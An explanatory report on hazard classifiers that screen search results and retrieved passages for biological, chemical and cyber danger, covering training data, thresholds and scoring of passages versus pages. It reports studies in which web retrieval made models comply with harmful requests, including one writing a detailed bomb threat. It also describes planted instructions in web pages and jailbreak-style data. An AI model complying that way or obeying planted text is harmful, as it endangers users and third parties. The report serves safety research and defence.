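# Hazard Classifiers for Search Results and Retrieved Passages

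## Why text is screened between the search tool and the model

A hazard classifier is a trained model that scores text for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber information. Developers use these classifiers to clean training data and to check what users type. They can also place one behind a search tool, where it scores the retrieved text before a language model reads it. A program called the retrieval filter then withholds any text that scores too high. Developers do this because a language model that can search can read technical text that was not in its training data.

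No published study appears to have run a hazard classifier on live search results and then measured the model's final answers. The evidence comes from related settings (training documents, user prompts, planted instructions, saved web pages), and figures measured in one setting may not hold in another.

### One query from search to answer

Suppose a student asks an assistant why some bird flu viruses start spreading among mammals. The model writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. A fetching tool downloads the most promising pages, such as a newspaper article, a health agency's fact sheet and a research paper with a long methods section. Extraction software removes menus, scripts and advertisements and converts PDF files to plain text.

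Research papers are long, so many systems split them into passages, or chunks, typically of a few hundred words, and index, retrieve and score each passage as one unit. The whole source is called the page, or document. A ranking step compares each passage with the query and keeps the few that match best. Some rankers count shared words and give rare words more weight; others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

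The hazard classifier then gives each remaining passage a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system withholds any passage that scores above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the system withholds a methods passage at 0.85 and lets through a fact sheet at 0.05. The hazard score is separate from the ranking score, which measures only relevance. For the student's question, the methods passage could easily score highest on both. The passages that pass the filter go into the model's context, which is the text the model can read while it writes.

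*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages: external sources, indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual name for giving a model outside text as it answers. Hazard screening fits most naturally between reranking and context assembly. A system splits and indexes a fixed library long before anyone asks a question, but it has to split and index live web results while the user waits.

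Some systems give the model whole pages, so the filter needs to classify pages as well as passages. It also needs to cover the short extracts in the list of search results, which reach the model unscreened if the filter checks only fetched pages.

### Knowledge that the weights lack

Instead of screening retrieved text, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The developer can remove hazardous documents from the training data, or use unlearning, a later round of training meant to suppress what the model learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes data filtering as increasingly common among frontier developers, and it seems more durable than unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, while filtered models take longer to regain the knowledge. They also tried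 actively suppressing a subject during the main training run. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many medical tokens (word fragments) to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone.

However hard it is to put knowledge back into the weights, a search tool doesn't need to do so. It supplies the passage as input, and the model needs only a general ability to read in order to use it. The model learned that ability from every other kind of text, so no biology filter removes it.

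O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on the full data, and others on data filtered to remove biology text of concern, using a keyword list followed in some cases by a trained classifier. They then took 1,000 abstracts from a collection of papers that experts had labelled as proxy knowledge, meaning expert knowledge close to what a weapons project would need but safe to publish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote one multiple-choice question from each abstract. It was instructed to write questions that had a single correct answer, that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

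Each model then took the test twice, once with only the question (closed-book) and once with the abstract also in its context (open-book). EleutherAI's companion blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the filtered model scored close to random guessing on the closed-book version and close to the unfiltered model on the open-book version. A small gap remained, and EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may draw on both the weights and the context.

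The test differed from an assistant's use of a search tool in several ways. It was easier in one respect, because no search took place. The model always received the right abstract with nothing misleading beside it, which EleutherAI likens to retrieval that never fails. In other respects, the test probably understates the problem. The models were small, had no instruction training and read far less well than those behind commercial assistants, and an abstract contains much less than a full paper. Choosing one of four answers is also very different from following a laboratory protocol. Still, these differences don't seem to undermine the basic finding that a model can use a passage on a subject its developers kept out of its training.

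One defence, circuit breaking, did reduce open-book scores. It is an extra round of training, after the main one, that adds small sets of adjustable weights to several layers of the model. The training leaves the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text but, on hazardous text, turns it at right angles to its original direction, which scrambles the processing. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when given the abstract. A defence can therefore change how the model processes hazardous text without removing the text.

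Circuit breaking is easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no dangerous biology in it, quickly made it ineffective. When they combined further training on biology papers with the open-book test, all of their defences failed. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers doesn't face the same attack, and could use circuit breaking alongside a retrieval filter.

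The open-book result also has an upside, because if dangerous knowledge sits outside the weights, somebody can decide who gets it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could open databases of dual-use knowledge (useful for both good and harm) to trusted users and close them to everyone else. A retrieval filter could apply the same policy to the open web, with a higher blocking threshold, or no filtering, for a vetted virologist.

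### Retrieval also weakens refusals

Access to search can also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, which is a separate effect. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models access to Wikipedia or web search and measured how often they refused harmful or biased requests. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of the time without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 55% or 82% with web search, depending on the search software. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to between 85% and 89%. Safety reminders in the prompt reversed some of the decline, but not consistently.

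*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examines which part of the process is responsible for harmful answers. The researchers paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real, unaltered web pages and had another model rate the answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open-weight models, the average rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with one. Pages that argued against the harmful act, such as safety warnings, still raised it to 2.25, while irrelevant pages did not raise it. The researchers found that harmful details in the answers that followed warning pages were often not on the page and came from the model's own weights. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one when given a page of evacuation instructions for fire wardens.

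The second effect occurs when a harmless page on a sensitive topic makes a model less likely to refuse, and the model then gives dangerous information it already had. A hazard classifier does little to prevent this, because it would correctly pass a harmless page such as evacuation instructions. The effect may also be mostly a problem of weakly trained models. Nawal and colleagues measured a rise of less than a tenth of a point from warning pages on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but a rise of 0.61 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these is a current model, and both studies tested general harms without focusing on weapons knowledge. The case for screening retrieved text for hazard therefore has to rest on the open-book result.

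### The user could read the page directly

O'Brien and colleagues raise the most awkward objection in a footnote. If a model can find dangerous text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model is likely to add little. Their experiment doesn't resolve this objection, because the questions were supposed to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract, and such a person would hardly need the model.

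A model can do more than fetch pages. It can find the relevant papers for a novice who may not know the vocabulary to search a field well, or be able to tell which three of two hundred papers matter. It can also turn a terse methods section into steps and answer questions about it. A filter leaves the page on the web, so if it has any value against a person with a web browser, that value lies in denying them the model's help with selection and explanation.

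Some evidence suggests that models add to what novices can do with search alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use several leading models of mid-2025. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. The internet-only group could search freely but had to avoid AI summaries in the results. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This large gain over search counts against the strong form of the objection.

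But it doesn't show that the gain came from retrieved text. Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, which suggests that much of the useful knowledge was already in the models' weights, where a retrieval filter would not affect it. One of the eight task sets, a virology design problem, comes closer to isolating the effect of explanation, because every participant received the published paper behind it. Zhang and colleagues describe this set as more like interpreting a paper than searching the literature. But the models did not receive the paper and had to find their own sources.

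Results from physical laboratory work are weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without language models. Access to the models did not improve the main outcome, which was completing a series of tasks that stand in for building a virus from genetic material. However, so few people in either group succeeded that the comparison is largely inconclusive. The models did help with cell culture, where participants needed less time and fewer attempts. People who used the models more did not do better.

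There is less evidence on what search adds to a model than on what a model adds to search. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work at OpenAI found that web browsing substantially improved results on the company's biology-risk evaluations. Answering the objection properly would require comparing three groups of novices: one with search alone, one with a model and unfiltered search, and one with the same model and filtered search. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. For now, the filter probably matters for novices, who need material selected and explained for them, and much less for trained biologists, who can do without that help.

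The objection also depends on the user and the model being able to reach the same pages. That is mostly true on the open web, but not when an assistant searches a licensed database or a company's internal library that the user can't otherwise access. In those cases, the filter controls the user's access to the text.

### Three neighbouring checks

An assistant usually has other safeguards, and a retrieval filter is easy to confuse with them.

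A model, or a classifier in front of it, decides whether to refuse a prompt by checking whether the user's request looks harmful. This check can miss hazardous pages, because a person who asks for a summary of a linked paper has typed nothing alarming, and an agent on a long, innocent research task may reach a hazardous page through a query that no human wrote. Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, on saved web pages. When each page came with the harmful request, the classifier flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. When they replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, the classifier flagged 35.0%. When it saw pages alone, it flagged 39.4% of those that directly enabled the harmful act. Meta built Llama Guard for conversations and general harms, so these figures do not estimate how well a classifier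 trained on biology papers would perform, but they do show that good results on requests are very weak evidence of good results on pages.

A list of blocked sites filters by address, before any text arrives. This takes almost no computation and makes sense for a site that exists to publish weapon instructions, but it is far too coarse for scientific literature. One journal's site may hold thousands of harmless papers and a few worrying ones, and a copy of a worrying one at a new address gets past the list. Nawal and colleagues call their test of pages alone "URL filtering", but the classifier in that test worked on the page's text.

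Detectors for planted instructions score retrieved text at the same point in the pipeline as hazard filters, before the model uses it. They flag text meant to steer the model, such as a command that an attacker hides in a web page to make the model forward the user's files to a stranger. A hazard classifier instead flags text that would be dangerous in the hands of a reader. It lets the file-forwarding command through because the command contains no biology. A genuine paper on virus transmission gets past the detector, since it has no commands in it. The user is the attacker's victim in the first case, but in the second may be the person who wants the dangerous text.

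Most research on retrieval security deals with attackers of this kind. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 135 works and sorts the attacks into four groups: poisoned sources, manipulated searches, misuse of retrieved context, and theft of private records. None of these groups covers accurate, unaltered text that a user should not get help with. The closest topic in the survey is access control for private records, where policies limit what the system may reveal. Those policies can follow rules set by a record's owner, but pages on the open web have no hazard labels, so a classifier has to infer the hazard from the text.

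## How a hazard classifier is trained

A developer writes down what counts as hazardous, gathers thousands of texts that fall on either side of that definition, and labels each one "hazardous" or "harmless". Training then adjusts a language model until its scores agree with the labels. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the examples, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of text, which may not be what the developer intended. If every hazardous example is a research paper and every harmless one is a recipe, the model can match every label just by recognising research papers.

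### From a written policy to a score

A usable policy is much narrower than "dangerous chemistry". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the policy used for chemical weapons, which covers acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting round export controls and suppliers' checks. A separate list gives topics the classifier should allow, such as the chemistry of cooking, high-school laboratory work and vague general information about chemical weapons. That list also includes hacking and bomb-making, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

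The most useful harmless examples are those that look hazardous. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. Security experts labelled the attacks and legitimate requests that resemble them, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or a request to check some code for vulnerabilities. Without examples like these, a classifier can do well in training by flagging anything that mentions a vulnerability, and would then block much of what a security team reads.

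Fine-tuning starts with a model already trained on general text. The model turns a passage into a list of numbers, h, and a small added layer turns h into a score p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are adjustable numbers and σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty for each example is −ln p if its label is hazardous and −ln(1 − p) if its label is harmless. A hazardous passage that scores 0.9 has a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 has a penalty of 2.30. Training adjusts w, b and usually the model's own weights to lower the total penalty. Kramár and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained only an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal states while it processes the text.

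The developer then tests the classifier on texts held back from training. Holding back a random tenth of the examples makes the test too easy, because those texts come from the same sources as the training texts. Kramár and colleagues used test sets that differed in kind from the training data. One of their probes missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks buried in very long stretches of harmless code. The training data did not include that format, so a random split would not have exposed the problem. Other probe designs fixed most of the problem without any long training examples.

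### A filter built from biology papers

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* shows these steps for biology documents. They started with two sets of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Both sets came with WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. One contains 24,453 papers with proxy knowledge, and the other contains 66,360 papers on general biology. WMDP's makers left out of the general set any papers that matched keywords for the test's biosecurity topics. This keeps dangerous papers out of the harmless set, but it probably also removes many harmless papers that resemble dangerous ones, such as a paper about a worrying virus.

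A classifier trained only on journal articles would filter the web poorly, because it learns to recognize hazard among abstracts, methods sections and citations. It may score a forum post too low if the post explains the same technique as a paper but uses slang and has none of those features. It is more likely to score news too high than too low, because a story about an outbreak shares much of its vocabulary with virology papers, and the training set has no harmless news stories from which the classifier could learn that these words are often innocent.

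To add variety to the training data, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, rewrite each proxy paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They instructed the model to keep all technical terms and numbers in the lectures and articles. They also had it rewrite a sample of the general papers, which should stop the classifier from treating a lecturing tone as a sign of hazard. They kept all versions of a paper together in either the training or the test data, so that the classifier wasn't tested on rewrites of papers it had trained on.

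The researchers also had the larger Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 real documents from a web collection, all of which had matched the project's list of biology keywords. They prompted it to label borderline text as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID, so the labels favour over-filtering. They then added documents on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law as harmless examples, so the finished filter should pass text about offensive hacking. A developer who wants to catch that text needs another classifier.

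The 198,184 training documents break down as follows:

| Source of the text | Hazardous (proxy knowledge) | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents with labels from WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites as lectures, exams and articles | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

About two-thirds of the hazardous examples are rewrites by a small language model, and none of the rewrites is a forum post. What the classifier learned about hazardous text outside journals therefore depends heavily on how that model writes lectures.

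The classifier is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but does not write it. It did better than BERT and SciBERT, two older models of the same type, probably because it can take in 8,192 tokens at once. O'Brien and colleagues cut longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

The researchers read samples of what their filters had removed. They did not measure how often the classifier was right on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. In the samples, the filters had often removed non-technical articles about the economic and social effects of COVID by mistake. Most of the removed posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, also looked harmless. The researchers suspect that translation exercises caused further errors, since the classifier had been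 trained only on English.

There is some indirect evidence that the classifier kept hazardous documents out of the training data. On WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8%. A model trained without the documents that matched the keyword list scored 39.9%. When the researchers used the classifier to restore some of those documents in the last stage of training, the score was 41.2%. The documents that the classifier judged safe seem to have taught the model very little of what the test covers.

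### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe similar work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They had no labelled documents to start from, and they compared several kinds of classifier:

- A list of hazardous names, with a score for how densely a document mentions them.
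- FastText, a very cheap method that learns from single words and pairs of adjacent words.
- Holdout loss, which compares two language models, one of them specialised in hazardous text. It flags a document if the specialised model predicts the wording much better than the ordinary one.
- A small language model fine-tuned on hazardous and harmless examples.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written policy.

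The researchers compared these methods by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 only when both are perfect. They did not compute F1 for the list of names because it was meant to catch only some of the hazards. The prompted Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

The test documents were all synthetic. Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of Sonnet without safety training wrote the hazardous ones by answering weapons questions from WMDP. These two sets are probably much easier to tell apart than harmless and hazardous pages from the real web.

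Later results support this suspicion, because the method that came first on synthetic text did worse on real documents. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. They then trained new language models on the filtered data. Filtering with the small model alone reduced accuracy on WMDP questions, as intended, but filtering with both models raised it slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle for a simple prompt.

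The best filter used the small model alone, and Chen and colleagues report that it reduced harmful capability by 33%. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 42% for the *Deep Ignorance* model whose last training stage used the classifier, though the models and questions differ too much for a fair ranking. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in other abilities at their chosen threshold. The 33% figure measures the effect of filtering training documents on what a model learned, so a developer cannot use it to estimate what share of hazardous passages the classifier would catch in search results.

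### Training text written to order

A developer without labelled examples can have a language model write them. Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, started from their lists of forbidden and allowed content. They used a model trained only to be helpful, which rarely refuses, to write questions in every category and then both harmful and harmless answers. They removed any refusals, since a refusal labelled as harmful would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. They then created more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a simple example of the distinction the classifier has to learn, which is to allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

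The main advantage is that a developer can respond quickly to a new kind of hazard by adding a category to the policy, generating more text and retraining. The allowed list is just as useful. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from it and kept only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text, the classifiers became much less robust to attacks. Early experiments also suggested that adding categories to the list that an earlier version had wrongly blocked could reduce false positives.

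More synthetic text generally improved the classifiers, but jailbreaks generated automatically by a model were an exception. Many of these attacks never obtained an answer to the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The supposedly harmless examples from the same process were so close to the forbidden categories that they also interfered with training. The researchers therefore left this material out of the training data for their chemical-weapons classifiers.

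The best classifiers started from a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think that a model trained to be harmless has already learned what counts as harmful, for example any discussion of explosives, and that this conflicts with a narrow policy. They also tested two ways of producing the score. In one, an added layer outputs a number after every word, which lets the system stop a harmful answer partway through. In the other, the model completes a sentence saying whether the text was harmful. This second method was more accurate, and a retrieval filter could use it because it has the whole passage before it has to decide.

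These classifiers learned from chat questions and answers, which are very different from a methods section or a supplier's catalogue. *BioSafe-Guard*, a small classifier for prompts that ask for toxin designs, is an extreme case of narrow training, with 600 prompts built from one template. Its developers warn that the training didn't cover other languages, roleplay or requests spread over several turns. A passage from a virology paper is even less like its training data. To train a retrieval filter this way, a developer would probably need to have the model write abstracts, forum threads and news stories for every category in the policy. Of the studies here, only *Deep Ignorance* includes anything similar, in its lectures, exams and articles.

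### Asking a general model instead

A developer can also skip training, put the policy in a prompt and ask a general model whether each passage violates the policy. This needs no labelled data, and the developer can change the policy by editing the prompt.

Most of the evidence suggests that trained classifiers are more accurate than prompted models, at least when the training examples resemble the text in use. Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier with no examples, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples. Their trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, resisted more jailbreaks than any of these and added fewer refusals of ordinary conversations.

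Kramár and colleagues got more mixed results in the cyber domain. Their chosen probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of ordinary attack prompts. The probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 14.1% for Flash. But when another model disguised the attacks inside stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Training seems to have helped the probe tell attacks from harmless prompts when they resembled its examples, while the general model handled unfamiliar forms better. Web pages take many unfamiliar forms, so a prompted model could still be useful as a second check, despite Anthropic's disappointing result with one.

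The prompted models in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones would probably be more accurate, but they would also be better starting points for fine-tuning.

A general model can also label training data for a smaller classifier, as Llama did for *Deep Ignorance*. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale at Microsoft for general harms such as hate, self-harm and illegal activity. They did not focus on weapons knowledge. GPT-4o labelled three million web pages, and the researchers used 253,000 of them to train HarmFormer, a small classifier that sorts pages into "safe", "topical" (a neutral discussion of a harmful subject) and "toxic" (text that promotes or enables harm).

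A classifier trained on another model's labels tends to copy that model's errors. HarmFormer, trained on GPT-4o's labels, reached an F1 of 0.85 on toxic pages, but this measures agreement with those labels. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on a separate set of 491 pages labelled by human experts. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that merely reported hateful or violent incidents, and GPT-4o had made the same mistake.

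Prompts also don't transfer well between models. When Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's prompt with other models, F1 fell to 0.64 on Gemini 2 Flash and 0.06 on a version of DeepSeek's R1. A developer who changes models therefore has to test the prompt again.

A hazard classifier for science needs to sort texts by how much usable detail they contain. HarmFormer's middle category looks useful for near misses, but it depends partly on intent. Intent is a poor guide to weapons knowledge, since a paper written with entirely good intentions may describe methods in detail.

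### How biology, chemistry and cyber differ

In biology, the hazard is mostly in the protocol. A news story, a textbook chapter and a methods section can all name the same virus, but only the methods section may give the conditions and sequence of steps needed to repeat the work. Labels based on a paper's subject reflect this difference only roughly. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier removed a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease and a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. Losing a few such papers from a vast training collection does little harm, but in a search tool the same errors would hide relevant papers from a doctor who had asked about those diseases.

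In chemistry, many starting materials have ordinary industrial uses, so a substance's name is fairly weak evidence that a text is hazardous. Stronger evidence is a workable route to a controlled compound, with amounts, or an explanation of how to purify it or make it at scale. Sharma and colleagues' policy also covers acquisition, so a supplier's page or a guide to shipping rules could count as hazardous even if it contains hardly any chemistry. Expert text is harder to judge than everyday text. The same group's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% from a much harder one. A search tool for scientists will fetch a lot of text at the harder level.

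In cyber, working code usually matters more than explanation, because a script that exploits a flaw can be used immediately, while an article describing that type of flaw is ordinary teaching material. Defenders also use such scripts to test their own systems. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble both defensive requests and everyday coding.

A cyber label can also go out of date. Instructions for exploiting a flaw are most dangerous before a fix exists, and become less dangerous as people install the fix. A classifier that scores only the text can't detect this change. The filter would also need the date, or a lookup in a database of known flaws, and the developer would have to keep revising the labels.

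Developers' documents from 2026 describe cyber classifiers mainly as checks on user traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model, the company's first launch treated as having "High" cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. OpenAI later built on this approach for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model. For biological weapons, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, a failure of coverage rather than accuracy.

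No developer document from 2026 appears to give error rates for a chemical classifier, or for a cyber classifier on retrieved pages. The closest published figures come from Sharma and colleagues for chemistry questions and from Kramár and colleagues for cyber prompts.

### Moving a classifier to search results

Search tools return text that differs from the documents or prompts a classifier was trained on. Extraction software rarely removes everything around an article, so menus, cookie notices and lists of related headlines remain. Related headlines about an outbreak could raise the score of a harmless article, while a long block of advertising could lower the score of a dangerous paragraph. The web collection used for *Deep Ignorance* had already been automatically filtered for quality, so it was probably cleaner than what a search tool fetches.

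The extracts in a list of search results may contain only a sentence or two, which the search engine has picked because they match the query. A classifier trained on whole papers has few examples of text this short, and a sentence about growing a virus could come from a protocol or a museum's history page. Cutting labelled papers into short pieces would supply training text but not reliable labels, because harmless parts of a hazardous paper, such as the acknowledgements, would inherit its hazardous label. The same problem affects passages of a few hundred words, so a developer needs labels for the passages themselves.

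Many pages also mix topics. A forum thread can move from fish tanks to pesticides, and a book of conference abstracts may contain one worrying item among hundreds. Policies written for single questions and answers give little guidance on how to label such pages.

If a developer used the *Deep Ignorance* classifier on search results without the keyword list, it would also have to score pages such as gardening advice and football reports. These hardly appear in its training data, because the original system used the classifier only on documents the list had flagged, so all of its web examples had matched the list. The developer couldn't simply reuse the old threshold either, because a third of the training documents were hazardous, a far higher share than in ordinary search results. The share also varies between searches, since a sensitive query might return almost nothing but hazardous pages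 and near misses.

The best remedy is probably to train on the search tool's own output. A developer could save what the tool fetches, have a strong model label the passages, and ask experts to check a sample and all the borderline cases. The test set should come from websites and dates that the training set doesn't include. This is expensive because expert time is scarce and the saved collection would need protection, since it would contain the most hazardous passages the tool had found.

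Secrecy also makes it harder for other teams to find out where a classifier's labels went wrong, even when it is a sensible precaution. For example, O'Brien and colleagues blacked out the hazardous categories in their published labelling prompt, and BioSafe-Guard's developers review every access request by hand.

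## From passage scores to a decision about the page

A hazard classifier gives one score to each text it receives, but many pages are too long to score at once. The system has to split such a page into passages, score each one and combine the scores into a decision about the page. Even a good classifier can lead to bad decisions at this step, because a small error rate per passage can become a large error rate per page.

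### Why classifiers rarely take in a whole page

Every classifier has a maximum input length. ModernBERT, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used for their biology filter, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Many older classifiers stop at 512 tokens. The longer limit covers most news stories and fact sheets, but not a thesis, a long review article or a busy forum thread. Raw HTML, the code behind a web page, uses more tokens than the page's text alone. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of planted instructions on thousands of web pages. About 12% of the pages exceeded one detector's limit as HTML, but only 0.1% did after conversion to Markdown, a lightly formatted plain text.

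The other constraint is computation. Many language models compare every token with every other token, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the computation needed for those comparisons.

The least compute-intensive solution is to score only the beginning of a page. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, cut each input at 8,000 characters, or about 1,300 words. That limit was reasonable for the forum-style pages they tested, but in a research paper it might cover only the abstract and introduction, leaving out the methods section, which contains most of the hazard in biology.

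Results for general harms may understate this loss. When Mendu and colleagues doubled the input of the model behind HarmFormer from 512 to 1,024 tokens, F1 on toxic pages rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. A longer input would probably help a hazard classifier more, because a pornographic or hateful page is usually recognizable from its first few hundred words, while a paper's one dangerous paragraph may be on its ninth page.

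Longer inputs also have a drawback, because a few harmful sentences are harder to find in a lot of harmless text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed abusive and ordinary sentences into numbered lists and asked three small language models to pick out the abusive ones. With the number of abusive sentences fixed, the models found fewer of them as the number of ordinary sentences grew. Llama 3 8B also found more of the abusive sentences when they were near the beginning of the list than when they were near the end. A classifier fine-tuned on real documents may do better than these prompted models did on random lists of sentences, but the result is still a reason to distrust a single score for a very long page.

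Scoring very short pieces can produce many false positives. When Llama 3 judged sentences one at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic comments in one collection, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. This is partly because only 11% of the collection was toxic, but a single sentence also gives a model little context.

Passages of a few hundred words are a compromise, and they lose context too. A methods passage might give temperatures, times and volumes without naming the organism, because the name is in the title. One remedy is to put the page's title and section heading in front of every passage before scoring it. *WebSentinel* (2026), a detector of planted instructions, uses context in a similar way. To judge a pop-up on a Reddit page, for example, it keeps the main post and discards the comments, which may number in the hundreds. A hazard filter could also keep the main post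 for context, but it would still have to score the comments, since any of them could contain the dangerous text.

### Snippets, passages, pages and the whole context

A filter can make its decision about four different units of text:

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search snippet | The system can act before it fetches the page | A sentence or two rarely shows whether the page contains usable detail |
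| Passage | A flag shows which text to remove | The passage may not name the organism or substance it describes |
| Page | The title and surrounding text help to separate a protocol from a news report | One dangerous paragraph can get lost, and a flag doesn't show where it is |
| All text about to enter the context | The classifier can catch details that are dangerous only in combination | A flag covers several sources, so the system has to work out what to remove |

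Snippets are most useful as an early warning. A worrying snippet can be a reason to check the page more closely, but a harmless one is little evidence that the rest of the page is harmless.

Scoring everything at once is practical if the model receives only passages. Five passages of 512 words total 2,560 words, which fits easily within ModernBERT's limit, while five whole pages often wouldn't fit. Joint scoring like this matters most when someone has divided hazardous text among several passages.

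A system that gives the model only separate passages could decide on each passage without judging the whole page. If the model receives whole pages, or can request more of a page it has already found, the system also needs to make a decision about the page. Most research assistants that browse the web can do at least one of these.

### HTML or plain text

The developer also has to choose which form of the page to give the classifier. Ghadamyari and Habibi compared HTML with plain text for detecting planted instructions. They built forum-style pages from Reddit threads and planted an instruction in each attack page, for example in visible text, an image description or a block of code. Small models then scored either the page's HTML or the plain-text passage that the search step had indexed.

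AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-attack text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kev-4B, the best of the small models, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on HTML and 0.87 on plain text. Two other models also did better on HTML than on plain text, one with 0.85 versus 0.81 and the other with 0.75 versus 0.63.

But Ghadamyari and Habibi caution that the HTML input may have covered more of the page than a single passage did, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra text.

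BrowseSafe++ offers a cleaner comparison, because Chen and colleagues checked that the same planted instruction appeared in every version of a page. The detector they trained reached an F1 of 0.98 on HTML and 0.93 on Markdown, so HTML can help even when the instruction is present in both. But GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both formats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on Markdown.

For hazard classification, plain text is probably a better default than HTML. HTML can reveal that someone has hidden an instruction from human readers, which is a strong sign of an attack. But a laboratory protocol is usually visible to readers, and its tags are very weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. Markup also takes up input space that could hold more of the article. The extraction software should still keep headings, tables and image descriptions, since a table may contain the quantities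 that make a protocol usable. If the HTML advantage in Ghadamyari and Habibi's test came mainly from covering more of the page, the benefit of greater coverage could well carry over to hazard classification.

### Rules for combining passage scores

Suppose a page has n passages with scores p₁ to pₙ. These are the main ways to turn them into one score for the page:

- Maximum: max(p₁, …, pₙ), the highest score on the page. Under the any-passage rule, the filter flags the page if this score is above the threshold.
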